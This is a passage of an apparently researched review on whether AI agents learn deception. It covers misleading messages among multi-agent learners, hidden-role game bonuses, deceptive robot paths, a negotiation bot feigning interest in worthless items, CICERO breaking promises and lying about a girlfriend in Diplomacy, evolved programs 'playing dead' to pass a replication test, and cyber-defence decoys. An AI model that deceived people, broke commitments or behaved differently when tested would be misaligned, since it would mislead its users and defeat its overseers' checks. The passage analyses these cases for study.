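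A second interpreter, applied to each agent's combined information, showed that the selfish agent's false messages had distorted its teammates' own estimates of which areas the team had covered. This is direct evidence of a false belief in the functional sense. Even if the selfish agent had only adopted a different code, which an interpreter trained on its teammates would misread, the frozen teammates would misread it too because they still used the old code.

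Average rewards over 100 episodes were as follows. "Split coverage" is a variant in which only the right half of the grid earns points.

| Task | Agents | Fully cooperative team | Selfish agent can send messages | Selfish agent cannot send messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cooperative | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Selfish | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Cooperative | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
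| | Selfish | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Cooperative | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Selfish | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

Without the channel, the selfish agent earned less reward than its cooperative teammates in all three tasks. With the channel, its reward more than doubled and its teammates' reward fell sharply. The published standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between repeated training runs.

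The team recovered most or nearly all of its loss when it resumed training with the selfish agent present. The selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned without a communication channel. This agrees with the worked example, in which false signals stop benefiting the sender once receivers adapt. But only one side adapted at a time, first the selfish agent and then the team. Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint adaptation to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selfish agent would have found new ways to mislead the team if both had adapted together.

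They also removed the conflict of interest by giving the selfish agent the left half of a divided grid and the team the right half, while messages still passed between them. Access to the channel then made no difference to either side's reward, but it did again when the selfish agent shared the right half with the team. Competition for the same cells was therefore necessary for the harmful messages, at least in this task.

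In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) checked Blumenkamp and Prorok's result by running the published code with smaller groups. They made the selfish agent send correct messages while it continued to pursue its own reward. The team then did about as well as when the selfish agent sent nothing, so most of the damage came from the false messages rather than from the selfish agent's presence on the grid. Because the check used the original code, it would not reveal an error there.

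Piazza and Behzadan also tested a defense that receivers can use without further training. Each agent reports its observation, and the others work out what they would have done in its place. If the reporting agent repeatedly acts differently, they stop trusting its messages. The defense still worked after the team retrained, whereas a filter that had learned what honest messages normally look like failed because the team's messages had changed. However, agents were too suspicious, distrusting an honest teammate more often than they trusted the selfish one.

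### Learning from other agents' signals

In both sets of experiments, an agent misled others by changing what they observed. *Deception in Social Learning*, a review with no experiments of its own, considers agents that can also reward one another directly. Agent j then learns from

total reward = reward from the environment + rewards from other agents.

Researchers introduced such rewards between agents to encourage cooperation, but the review warns that agents could misuse them. In the game Harvest, for example, agents gather apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. An agent with unlimited rewards to give could reward the others for exploring less and so keep most of the apples for itself.

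The review describes this possibility as barely explored, and whether such payments would deceive anyone is arguable. An agent that is better off after payment has been bribed rather than deceived. It has a false belief only if it treats the payment as a sign that the action is worthwhile in itself, and so keeps exploring too little after the payments stop. A learner that receives the payment and the action's own reward as one combined number cannot tell them apart. One safeguard might be to make givers give up something for each payment. The review reports that in experiments by Lupu and Precup, the most successful scheme for cooperation deducted each gift from the giver's own reward.

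The review also cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which corrupting a single agent's observations cut a team's win rate in the game *StarCraft II* from 98.9% to 0%. The experimenters supplied the false information, so the result shows how much damage such information can do through a trusted channel, but not that another agent would learn to exploit that channel.

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) analyses a way to exploit the learning process. Two players each make small random changes to their actions and keep those that seem to help. The second player intercepts a signal correlated with the first player's random changes and adds a multiple of that signal to its own action. The first player mistakes some of the second player's influence for the effect of its own changes, and it makes the same error at every step. Under certain conditions the two settle into what the paper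 calls a "deceptive Nash equilibrium".

The researchers wrote the deceptive step into the second player's algorithm, so this is supplied deception. The result still shows a limit to what a receiver can achieve by adapting. The first player keeps learning throughout, but it is unaware of the interference and learns the wrong lesson. The retrained team in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment had an easier task, because the selfish agent's policy stayed fixed while the team learned.

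### Does the sender need a model of the receiver?

Philosophers who define deception by intent would still deny that these agents deceive, since a robot with a lamp has no idea that other robots hold beliefs. The functional definition doesn't require intent, but the objection also has implications for what such agents can do.

*Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* makes the stronger claim that even honest signals require an agent to model the other's mind. The evolved robots are a counterexample, since their small networks developed both honest and misleading signals, though crowding around the food helped those signals emerge. Without such help, a model of the listener may well be what enables two learners to start communicating.

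In the grid experiment, the training algorithm did use a complete model of the receivers, because it calculated how their networks would respond to each message. The selfish agent retained only the habits that this training produced, which explains why it kept sending messages that no longer worked after the team retrained. It then earned 32.9 points in the main task, compared with 45.5 for a selfish agent that could not send messages. An agent that could track its teammates' beliefs might have noticed the change and tried something else. The objection is therefore right about flexibility, and the false signals in these experiments are poor evidence that an agent could adjust its deception to a new audience.

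Requiring an explicit model of beliefs would also exclude most cases in which nobody designed the deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes "deceptive reinforcement learning", in which designers train agents both to complete a task and to manipulate an observer's beliefs. Those agents come closer to deceiving intentionally, but their designers gave them the goal of deceiving.

An experimenter could test whether reward alone had taught the sender to model its receivers by freezing the sender's weights after training and then changing the teammates that receive its messages. If the sender could see that these teammates had stopped responding and then changed its messages, that would be evidence that it was tracking their beliefs, or at least their reactions.

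## Do robots and game-playing agents discover deception or receive it as a goal?

Experimenters can reward an agent when others misread it, which gives it a reason to track what they believe. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) did this for one team in a simulated game. Engineers who build deceptive robots also usually start with the goal of deceiving. But researchers have also reported deception that developers did not set as a goal, in programs that Facebook trained to negotiate and in CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* honestly.

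### Rewarding an agent for being misread

In Aitchison and colleagues' game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him. One green soldier earns points by cutting down trees, whatever happens to the general. Soldiers can see only five or six tiles and cannot talk. Only the red soldier can see which team others belong to, so blue soldiers must recognise their teammates by how they move and shoot.

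Red earns 10 points for killing the general, loses 10 if blue rescues him and gets 5 if time runs out. In half of the training runs, red also received a bonus for actions that should make other players less likely to think it was red. The bonus comes from Bayes' rule. If another player sees red take action a, it should multiply its belief that red is red by

ρ = π_red(a) / [ P(red) π_red(a) + P(green) π_green(a) + P(blue) π_blue(a) ].

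Here π_red(a) is the probability that a red soldier would take action a in that situation, and P(red) is the probability the observer gave to red beforehand. The other terms work the same way. Red's total reward at each step is

reward from the game + α × (−log ρ, added up over the other players),

so red gains when ρ is below 1 and loses when it is above 1.

Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a stranger is red. A red soldier would fire east with probability 0.6, and a green or blue one with probability 0.1. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so ρ is 3, and a shot raises the observer's belief to 60%. Red's bonus is −log 3, or about −1.1. If red instead walks to a tree, which red soldiers do with probability 0.1 and others with probability 0.35, ρ is 1/3. The observer's belief falls to about 7% and red's bonus is +1.1. (The numbers are invented.)

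Red doesn't know what the observer has seen, which matters because firing at the general is incriminating only if the observer knows that the general is there and that red can see him. Aitchison and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict how each of the other players would interpret red's actions. They trained it on the other agents' actual predictions and removed it after training. They set α to 0.5, which in early tests made the bonus about a quarter of the agent's reward.

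Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without. Blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when the red agent had the bonus, and 0.707 when it didn't. A blue soldier guessing from team sizes alone would have scored 0.659. The researchers conclude that deceptive opponents left blue soldiers worse informed than if they had observed nothing. Four runs are too few to support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, which includes 0.659.

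Red's game results improved much less. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the gain appeared only at the end of training. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up with the same results.

Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive, even though their role gave them good reason to hide. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful in this game than they had expected or hard to discover. The modest gain from the bonus suggests that it was hard to discover, unless the bonus improved red's play in some other way. A disguise may help only after a long run of well-chosen moves, which an agent is unlikely to find by chance.

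The green soldier, which received no bonus, became steadily more deceptive during training. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers, so green learned to look like something else. If so, the deception that the designers gave red as a goal led green to develop its own. The evidence of deception is weaker for green than for red. The researchers measured green's deception by the bonus it would have received, which depends on green's own estimate of what others believed, so the measure does not show that green fooled anyone.

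### Robots designed to mislead

In *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang and Zhu (2019) assume a robot has the goal of deceiving and calculate how it should do so. An evading drone has 40 steps to reach one of two harbours, labelled Normandy and Calais. A pursuing drone has the goal of finishing close to the evader but isn't told which harbour is the target.

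The evader minimises an objective that combines the effort of moving with its distance from the harbours. Before the last step, the objective includes the squared distances to both harbours, weighted roughly equally. At the last step, it includes only the distance to the true harbour. The sum of the two squared distances is smallest halfway between the harbours, so the evader first heads for the midpoint. It turns towards the true harbour about halfway through the game, because a late dash would take too much effort. The designer can change the weights to make the evader head more towards the wrong harbour early on, but it then finishes further from the true one.

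The pursuer knows that the evader may be hiding its destination. It starts with some probability b that the harbour is Calais and updates it after each step to

b′ = b·p / ( b·p + (1 − b)·q ),

where p is the probability of the evader's new position if it is going to Calais, and q is the probability if it is going to Normandy. Suppose Calais is correct but the pursuer starts at 0.1. If four successive positions are each twice as likely under Calais, its belief rises to 0.64, and three more such positions take it to 0.93. While the evader heads for the midpoint, p and q are nearly equal, so the belief fluctuates without settling. The path mostly keeps the pursuer uncertain, but if the pursuer started with the wrong harbour in mind, it also delays the correction.

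In the simulations, a pursuer that updated its belief and acted on it at once got close to the evader by the end, whatever it believed at the start. Pursuers that waited until the evader's destination was clear, or copied its path one step behind, did much worse. The pursuer could also try to deceive the evader about its speed, which helped a slow pursuer pretending to be fast but not a fast one pretending to be slow.

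To measure the overall effect, Huang and Zhu define a "price of deception". Leaving out a constant that they add to both the top and the bottom, it is

weighted total cost when nobody hides anything / weighted total cost under deception.

A value below 1 means that deception made the group worse off, and a value above 1 means that it helped. In a hypothetical case, the pursuer's cost is 40 and the evader's is 60 without deception, compared with 70 and 50 with it. With equal weights, the price is 50/60, or about 0.83. The result depends on whose costs the designer chooses to include, and counting only the evader's gives 60/50, or 1.2.

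Huang and Zhu wrote a preference for ambiguity into the evader's cost function and computed its moves from equations, so their drones didn't learn to deceive. They tested the method only in numerical simulations. Their result concerns how well deception can work between rational opponents, not whether it would emerge.

People are harder to fool repeatedly because they remember earlier tricks. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019) describes experiments in which Dragan and colleagues programmed a robot arm to approach one of two targets in three misleading ways. The arm could head for the wrong target first, alternate between the two, or stay midway between them until late in the movement. Each method fooled people once but failed when they saw it again.

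Ayub and colleagues applied these paths to a simulated wheeled robot and added versions that changed target at the last moment, as well as a direct, honest path. After the robot used a path, their program became less likely to choose it again. Sixty students each watched 20 runs and moved a slider to show which target they expected. Thirty saw paths chosen by the program and thirty saw paths chosen at random, and the program's choices misled students more effectively. The honest path also fooled people once they had learned to expect tricks, because it starts just like a feint. However, one of the two measures, "confusion", counts how much people changed their minds, so it can record doubt where nobody held a false belief.

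Ayub and colleagues also describe earlier work by Wagner and a co-author in which a mobile robot used a model of another robot to deceive that robot in hide-and-seek. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) set deception as the objective in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, where they tested learned deceptive motion on a real boat and a real drone.

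Among the robots in these experiments, only the evolved ones described earlier came to deceive without being given deception as a goal, and they learned in simulation. For the others, including the physical robot arm, boat and drone, the designers supplied the deception as a path, a cost function or an objective. None of these studies shows physical robots that learned to deceive one another through their own interactions.

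### Negotiators that pretended to want things

Game-playing programs provide more evidence that deception can arise without anyone requesting it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained neural networks to divide a small collection of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each negotiator had its own secret values for the items, which added up to 10 points across the collection. Its score was the total value of the items it received, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

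The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, one copy negotiated with a frozen copy and adjusted its weights to score more points. In a method they call "rollouts", the program wrote ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

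They found "numerous cases" in which the improved program showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as a concession. In their example, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the human only the ball and asked for everything else. When the human refused, it asked for only the hats, and the human agreed. The program scored 10 and the human 6. If the human had held out for one hat, the human would have scored 8 and the program 5.

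Lewis and colleagues say that their agents learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals". The reward supports this claim because it depended only on the agent's own items, not on what the other side believed. The deception therefore counts as "permitted" rather than "rewarded".

But the paper doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred, or how often the purely imitative program did the same, so the claim lacks the comparison it needs. Lewis and colleagues describe the human negotiators as "generally honest", but the program could have copied any exceptions. Asking for everything is also an ordinary opening demand. In the example, the program never said that the books were valuable to it, although the human could easily have drawn that conclusion.

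It is also unclear how much of the deception was learned. The program in the example used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. With rollouts, a program searches for a profitable message during the conversation without changing its weights, so it could find a bluff even if training had never favoured bluffing. Counting feigned concessions separately for the imitative program, the reinforcement learner and the program with rollouts would show where the concessions came from.

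Against the imitative program, the version with both improvements scored 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people, it scored 4.6 to their 4.2, and only 57.2% of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitative version. People often preferred no deal to giving in, which the program couldn't learn from a frozen training partner. Later researchers have used the same task to study how language models mislead one another about what items are worth, as in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025).

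Park, Goldstein and colleagues give further examples in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play *StarCraft II*, sent forces to places it was not going to attack to distract opponents who couldn't see the whole map. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed people into folding. Both programs trained for games in which fooling the other player is a normal way to win. They are good evidence that agents can learn to bluff through training, but they provide little evidence about agents that could earn the same reward honestly.

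In another of their examples, researchers running a simulation of evolving programs used a test to remove variants that copied themselves too quickly. Some programs evolved to "play dead" during the test and escaped removal, which the researchers did not want. A program survived whenever the test misjudged it, so selection directly rewarded fooling the test, and the researchers had accidentally supplied deception as a goal.

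### The dispute over CICERO

*Diplomacy* is a war game for seven players who negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and alliances usually end in betrayal because only individuals win. The CICERO agent combined a language model with a planner that chose its moves. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

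Meta's researchers said they had trained CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They trained it on a "truthful" subset of human games and tied its messages to its plans. According to Meta AI, CICERO first predicted what everyone would do and formed an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and the player it was addressing. It then wrote several messages based on that intent and filtered out any that were inconsistent with it.

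Park and colleagues argue that these measures failed. In game transcripts, they found broken promises that the original paper had not reported. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon after proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement, then said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

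In their strongest example, CICERO, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because CICERO planned to betray England before making the promise.

CICERO's developers gave a different account. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, a team member named Goff, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident. The developers could inspect its plan when it sent a message, and Goff said that it meant what it said and "genuinely" changed its plan later.

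This defence fits how the planner worked. The Decoder explains that CICERO recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message and played the latest version at the end of the turn. The honesty filter compared each message with CICERO's intent at that moment. In the design that Meta and The Decoder describe, CICERO did not have to keep an earlier promise or tell the other player when its plan changed.

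Small chances of a changed plan could add up to frequent broken promises. Suppose, hypothetically, that CICERO promises not to attack England, then recalculates its plan once for each of 20 more messages before the turn ends. If each recalculation has a 2% chance of switching to an attack, and CICERO never switches back, it keeps its promise with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It would break its promise about one time in three, even though every message matched its plan when sent.

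CICERO's own promises could also influence its later changes of plan. Its planner predicted other players' moves partly from the conversation, which included those promises. If it predicted that England, reassured by a promise, would leave its coast undefended, it would rate an attack there more highly and could switch to attacking when it next recalculated. CICERO could therefore benefit from England's false belief without ever planning to lie.

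CICERO can deceive other players without being designed to. Each message is honest when sent, but the planner may later choose a better move that breaks a promise. A designer who inspected messages one at a time would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the planner penalize broken promises or make CICERO tell the other player when its plan changed.

This mechanism may not explain every case. It would explain the North Sea promise only if CICERO's intent changed in England's favour after the agreement with Germany and then changed back, which is possible but looks unlikely from the transcript. Alternatively, the filter may have missed the promise. An intent was a list of moves, but the promise was about what CICERO would do if someone else invaded, so it might not have contradicted any move on the list. CICERO's saved intents from that game could settle the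 question, since they would show which moves it planned when it reassured England.

Some of CICERO's false statements had nothing to do with its moves, so a change of plan can't explain them. After a ten-minute breakdown, a player asked CICERO where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had learned from human players, who do give such excuses, and a filter for military plans would not have stopped this one. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped by making CICERO seem human, but one example can't show that anything in training favoured it for that reason.

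Goff's claim that CICERO meant its messages is also too broad. *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, reports that the original paper's expert raters judged about 10% of CICERO's messages inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game. The filter therefore let many inconsistent messages through, but the 10% includes mistakes about the board, so it isn't a rate of lying.

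### How often CICERO broke its word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CICERO was less honest than the people it played, which selected transcripts can't show. The study used 24 new games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining seats. The players knew that at least one opponent was a computer. They marked their own lies and the incoming messages they thought were lies. A separate program looked for promised moves that the sender then didn't make.

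| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken promises found | Share of messages | Share the receiver thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | – |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | – |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

By this measure, CICERO broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to one another, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected one another. People's suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because they caught only five of the 45 lies that human players admitted telling one another. Some players may also have distrusted CICERO because they recognised it as the computer.

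In a check of about 4,800 messages, the program that counted broken promises was right about only 51% of the cases it flagged, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It searched for promises about particular moves, so it couldn't detect a false offer of alliance, which is how many betrayals begin. If its accuracy differed between CICERO's messages and human ones, the comparison between CICERO and humans would be misleading.

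Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the sender didn't intend to deceive, because the change affects what the listener believes and does. Goff's defence relies on counting it as deception only if the sender intended to deceive. Under the functional definition, the remaining question is whether CICERO benefited.

Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped CICERO win the game in which it betrayed England. Wongkamjan and colleagues found some reason to doubt this. They ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. The messages were unrestricted, limited to discussing moves, or drawn at random from old games. Compared with random messages, the most useful kind added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the winner), with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead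 of Russia added 2.8. CICERO seems to have won mainly through its tactics, at least against copies of itself.

That average doesn't rule out a large gain from particular betrayals. Researchers could test this more directly by restarting saved games just before CICERO broke a promise and comparing three versions: one that kept the promise, one that broke it without warning and one that broke it after warning the other player. If CICERO did better without the warning, the other player's false belief had helped it. They could also run the same test with a planner that ignored CICERO's own earlier messages. If betrayals became less common, the promises had been making the planner more likely to choose betrayal.

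## Do cyber defence agents learn to deceive attackers?

Agents that learn to defend simulated computer networks use deception, mostly by setting up fake services for intruders to attack. In the best-studied cases, the designers put these decoys on the agent's list of actions, and the agent learns only when and where to use them. Most of the simulated attackers follow fixed scripts and never become suspicious, so it is hard to judge how much skill the deception takes.

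### How a network becomes a learning problem

Much of the evidence comes from the CAGE Challenges, public competitions that use a simulator called CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2. The defender ("blue") protects a factory's network of 13 machines, divided into user computers, enterprise servers and an operational section. The attacker ("red") starts with full control of one user computer and tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

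The state of the game includes which services each machine runs and how much access red has to it, but blue sees only part of this. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) describes blue's view as 52 bits, four for each machine. Two bits show whether red has scanned or attacked the machine, and two show red's level of access. Simulated users also set off false alarms.

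Red has to find the machines in a section, scan one for services, break in through a service, gain full control and then disrupt the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the layout and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, explores each section and tries to take it over before moving on. A third does nothing, which tests whether blue can tell when there is no threat.

Blue chooses one action per step. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove an intruder that doesn't yet have full control, restore a machine to its original condition, set up a decoy or do nothing. Its reward at each step is

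R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i,

where h is the number of ordinary machines that red fully controls and s is the number of servers. The value of r is 1 if blue restores a machine, and i is 1 if red disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from h allows for the first computer, which blue can never clear. If red controls three ordinary machines and one server while blue restores a machine, blue's reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1, or −2.2.

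The formula gives blue no points for fooling red. Decoys help blue only by slowing red down or exposing it.

### The decoy actions

According to the Defence Science and Technology Group, an Australian government research agency, an extended version of the first challenge in November 2021 gave blue an action called "Misinform". CAGE 2 has several decoy actions, such as DecoyApache, DecoyTomcat and DecoySSHD, each named after the service it imitates. Blue chooses a machine, and the simulator adds the fake service to it. If red tries to break in through that service, the attempt fails and reveals red's presence. Blue needs one step to set up a decoy, while red usually needs at least two to recognise it. Some decoys don't work on some machines because operating systems and open ports differ.

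Decoys account for 104 of the 145 actions that Kiely and colleagues count for Blue, the defending agent. Blue can use eight types of decoy and three other actions on each of 13 machines, and it can also monitor or do nothing. Published descriptions disagree about the number of decoy types, but the eight that Kiely and colleagues name fit their total. An untrained agent that chose actions at random would place a decoy 72% of the time, so frequent use of decoys isn't evidence that an agent has learned to deceive. Better evidence would be that training made it choose decoys that suited the machine and the attacker.

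CAGE 4 replaced the separate decoy actions with a single action, DeployDecoy. In the CAGE organisers' tutorial, *3 Decoy*, the blue agent chooses the machine but not the type of service to imitate. The agent therefore has less to learn about decoys.

### Why a learner would place decoys

A simplified example shows how an agent could learn to use decoys without modelling the attacker's beliefs. Suppose there is one real target, a breach costs the defender 10 points and each decoy costs 1. An attacker that can't tell them apart picks one target at random. With n decoys, the defender's expected loss is

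10 / (n + 1) + n.

Now suppose a second attacker recognises each decoy with probability 0.8 and picks at random from the targets it hasn't ruled out.

| Decoys | Expected loss if the attacker can't recognise decoys | Expected loss if it recognises each decoy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 10.13 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 10.38 |

Against the first attacker, an agent that tried different numbers of decoys and tracked its average losses would settle on two. It wouldn't need to know why they worked, or even that the attacker had beliefs.

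If the second attacker replaced the first, the agent would do slightly worse with its two decoys than with none, and it would have to learn again. A single decoy reduces the loss only if the attacker recognises it less than 80% of the time, because the expected loss is 6 + 5q, where q is the recognition rate.

The best number of decoys also depends on whether the reward penalises them. With n decoys and no penalty, the expected loss against the first attacker would be 10/(n + 1), so the agent would do best to place as many as it could. CAGE 2 has no penalty for decoys beyond the step each one takes to place, so its reward encourages more decoys than a real network's owner might want to maintain.

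### What the leading CAGE agents learned

The agent that won CAGE 2, built by a Cardiff University team, learned only part of its decoy strategy. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Bates and colleagues report that plain PPO had trouble choosing decoys for particular machines, sometimes placing the same decoy twice or choosing a less effective one. The team therefore added a fixed rule that picked the most effective decoy available for each machine. The neural network still decided when to place a decoy and on which machine.

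The agent in second place learned to choose the type of decoy as well. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022) built it at Apple from five overlapping groups of trained networks. The networks in each group voted on an action, and then the five groups voted on the final choice. The agent's total score was −57.14, compared with −54.57 for the winner (zero is perfect).

Kiely and colleagues found that this agent changed its decoys to suit the attacker. Against B-line, it placed many copies of one decoy, which imitates a service called Femitter. Against Meander, which attacks more widely, it used a wider range of decoys. This is good evidence that it had learned which decoys to use, since its designers had not told it to treat the two attackers differently. In 100-step games, it also mistakenly used an average of 4.72 actions on machines that the attacker couldn't reach.

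The evidence that agents learn when to deceive is weaker. The winning agent devoted a larger share of its actions to decoys in short games than in long ones, and Kiely and colleagues suggest that the best strategy may change late in a game. But an agent that always set up its decoys at the start and then switched to finding and removing the attacker would produce the same pattern. To show that the agent had learned when to deceive, researchers would have to compare its actions at the same step under different threats.

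It is unclear whether the agents needed decoys. The winner used far fewer than the second- and third-placed agents and relied more on analysing machines and removing the attacker before it gained full control, yet all three scored about the same. An effective defender could therefore use relatively little deception, although the comparison doesn't show how the winner would have done with no decoys.

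*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) removed the decoy actions from CybORG on the grounds that they had less impact than removing an intruder or restoring a machine. It also removed monitoring and added actions for patching, isolating and reconnecting machines. With so many changes at once, a different score wouldn't show what the decoys had contributed. Testing that would require retraining the same algorithm with and without decoys and changing nothing else.

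It would also help to test a third version, in which blue could block an attack and receive an alert without creating a fake service. Blue doesn't have to overcome any general distrust of services in a scripted attacker, so it may have learned only that a certain action blocks a certain attack. If it learned the same strategy with an openly defensive action, its success with decoys would be little evidence that it can deceive.

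Later methods have outscored the winner in the same game. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, trained a defender that keeps many guesses about the network's hidden state and beat the winner in most settings. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) reports better scores from a program that searches ahead through moves. A defender can therefore work out some of its strategy during the game instead of learning it all in advance, but the organisers still supply the decoys.

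### What decoys do to attackers that learn

In CAGE 2, the defender learns while the attacker follows a script. In *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021) instead trained attackers against fake systems they had added to CyberBattleSim, a network simulator that Microsoft had released that April. There was no defending agent, so the researchers chose the number and placement of the fake systems.

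The network had nine real nodes, which stood for machines, files and programs. A decoy looked like a real node but refused every connection. A honeypot let the attacker in and contained fake passwords and links to dummy machines. The attacker earned 1,000 points for taking over a real node and 5,000 for winning. It lost 100 points the first time it connected to a decoy or honeypot, and 10 for using a fake password.

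Walter and colleagues tested four attackers against different numbers of decoys or honeypots, placed first near the attacker's entry point. The table gives the percentage of games in which each attacker took over all the real nodes.

| Attacker | Wins against decoys | Wins against honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning (keeps a table of how well each action has paid) | 65.04% | 27.36% |
| Random (picks any valid action) | 59.08% | 18.92% |
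| Deep Q-learning (estimates the same values with a neural network) | 58.64% | 18.68% |
| Credential lookup (uses any unused password it has found) | 0% | 0% |

Honeypots were more effective than decoys, but the random attacker's results make it doubtful that deception was the main reason. That attacker has no expectations, so a fake machine can't mislead it, yet it did about as badly as the deep Q-learner. Walter and colleagues point out that the fake passwords increase the number of valid actions inside a honeypot. An attacker picking at random would therefore waste more moves there, even if the honeypot were clearly labelled.

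The credential attacker is a better example of deception, because it treats every password it finds as genuine. It earned less reward as researchers added decoys, because it kept trying to connect to them with useless passwords. Its win rate of zero is less informative, because it may also have failed to win without decoys.

Fake systems also hindered the attacker more when they were near its entry point than when they were near its goal. A single decoy had the most effect on the tabular and credential attackers when it copied the third or sixth node on the expected route. A defender could learn to exploit these differences, and Walter and colleagues planned to add one that learns to do so.

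The learning attackers also had help that a real intruder would not have. They received a 100-point penalty as soon as they touched something fake, and they could use it to improve over many attempts at the same network. Walter and colleagues included the penalty because touching a decoy would alert a real defender. But an intruder might not know that it had set off an alert, and might get only one attempt.

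### From simulators to real networks

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence that such a defender could work comes from simulators and small test networks. Training on a live network would be dangerous, and training on a realistic copy would be slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a test network on which one game took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million games played one after another would take at least 38 years.

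Decoy strategies learned in a simulator can fail after small changes to the network. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the operating systems of two enterprise servers, their best agent's total score fell from −57.14 to −172.3. They think its learned decoys no longer worked, because each decoy suits only certain operating systems. This is plausible, but the swap also changed which services the attacker could target, so failed decoys may not explain the whole drop. They consider such a swap unlikely in practice because defenders usually know what their machines run. Adding new attack routes, which they consider more realistic, lowered the score only to −71.2.

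Wolk and colleagues also altered the Meander attacker so that it sometimes wasted turns attacking machines it already controlled. Simple defenders did better against this less efficient attacker, but the average score of the team's best agent fell from −19.45 to −26.83. The altered attacker also tried to retake machines it had lost, which the agent hadn't seen in training. Some of the agent's skill at countering particular scripts didn't carry over to a less predictable opponent.

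Errors in the simulator can also affect what an agent learns. After CAGE 2 closed, the organisers corrected two bugs, one of which had made an attack fail on two user computers. Bates and colleagues retrained the winning agent on the corrected version, and its average score against B-line in 100-step games was −15.99 instead of −13.76. A later project, *CybORG++* (2024), released its own debugged version of the simulator.

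CAGE 4 made the attacker a little more realistic by allowing it to check for decoys. At each step on a machine it has scanned but not broken into, the standard attacker checks with probability 0.25. This probability depends on what the attacker has already done to that machine and its section of the network. It doesn't rise after the attacker encounters several decoys elsewhere, so the defender can't lose credibility by overusing them.

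Rice and colleagues show that scores in CAGE 4 depend strongly on the attacker's script. They wrote an attacker that gained full control faster and concentrated on disrupting services. KEEP, one of the two main published defenders, scored −187.32 against the standard attacker and −1,115.65 against the new one. The new attacker checked for decoys less often, so greater caution about deception doesn't explain the extra damage.

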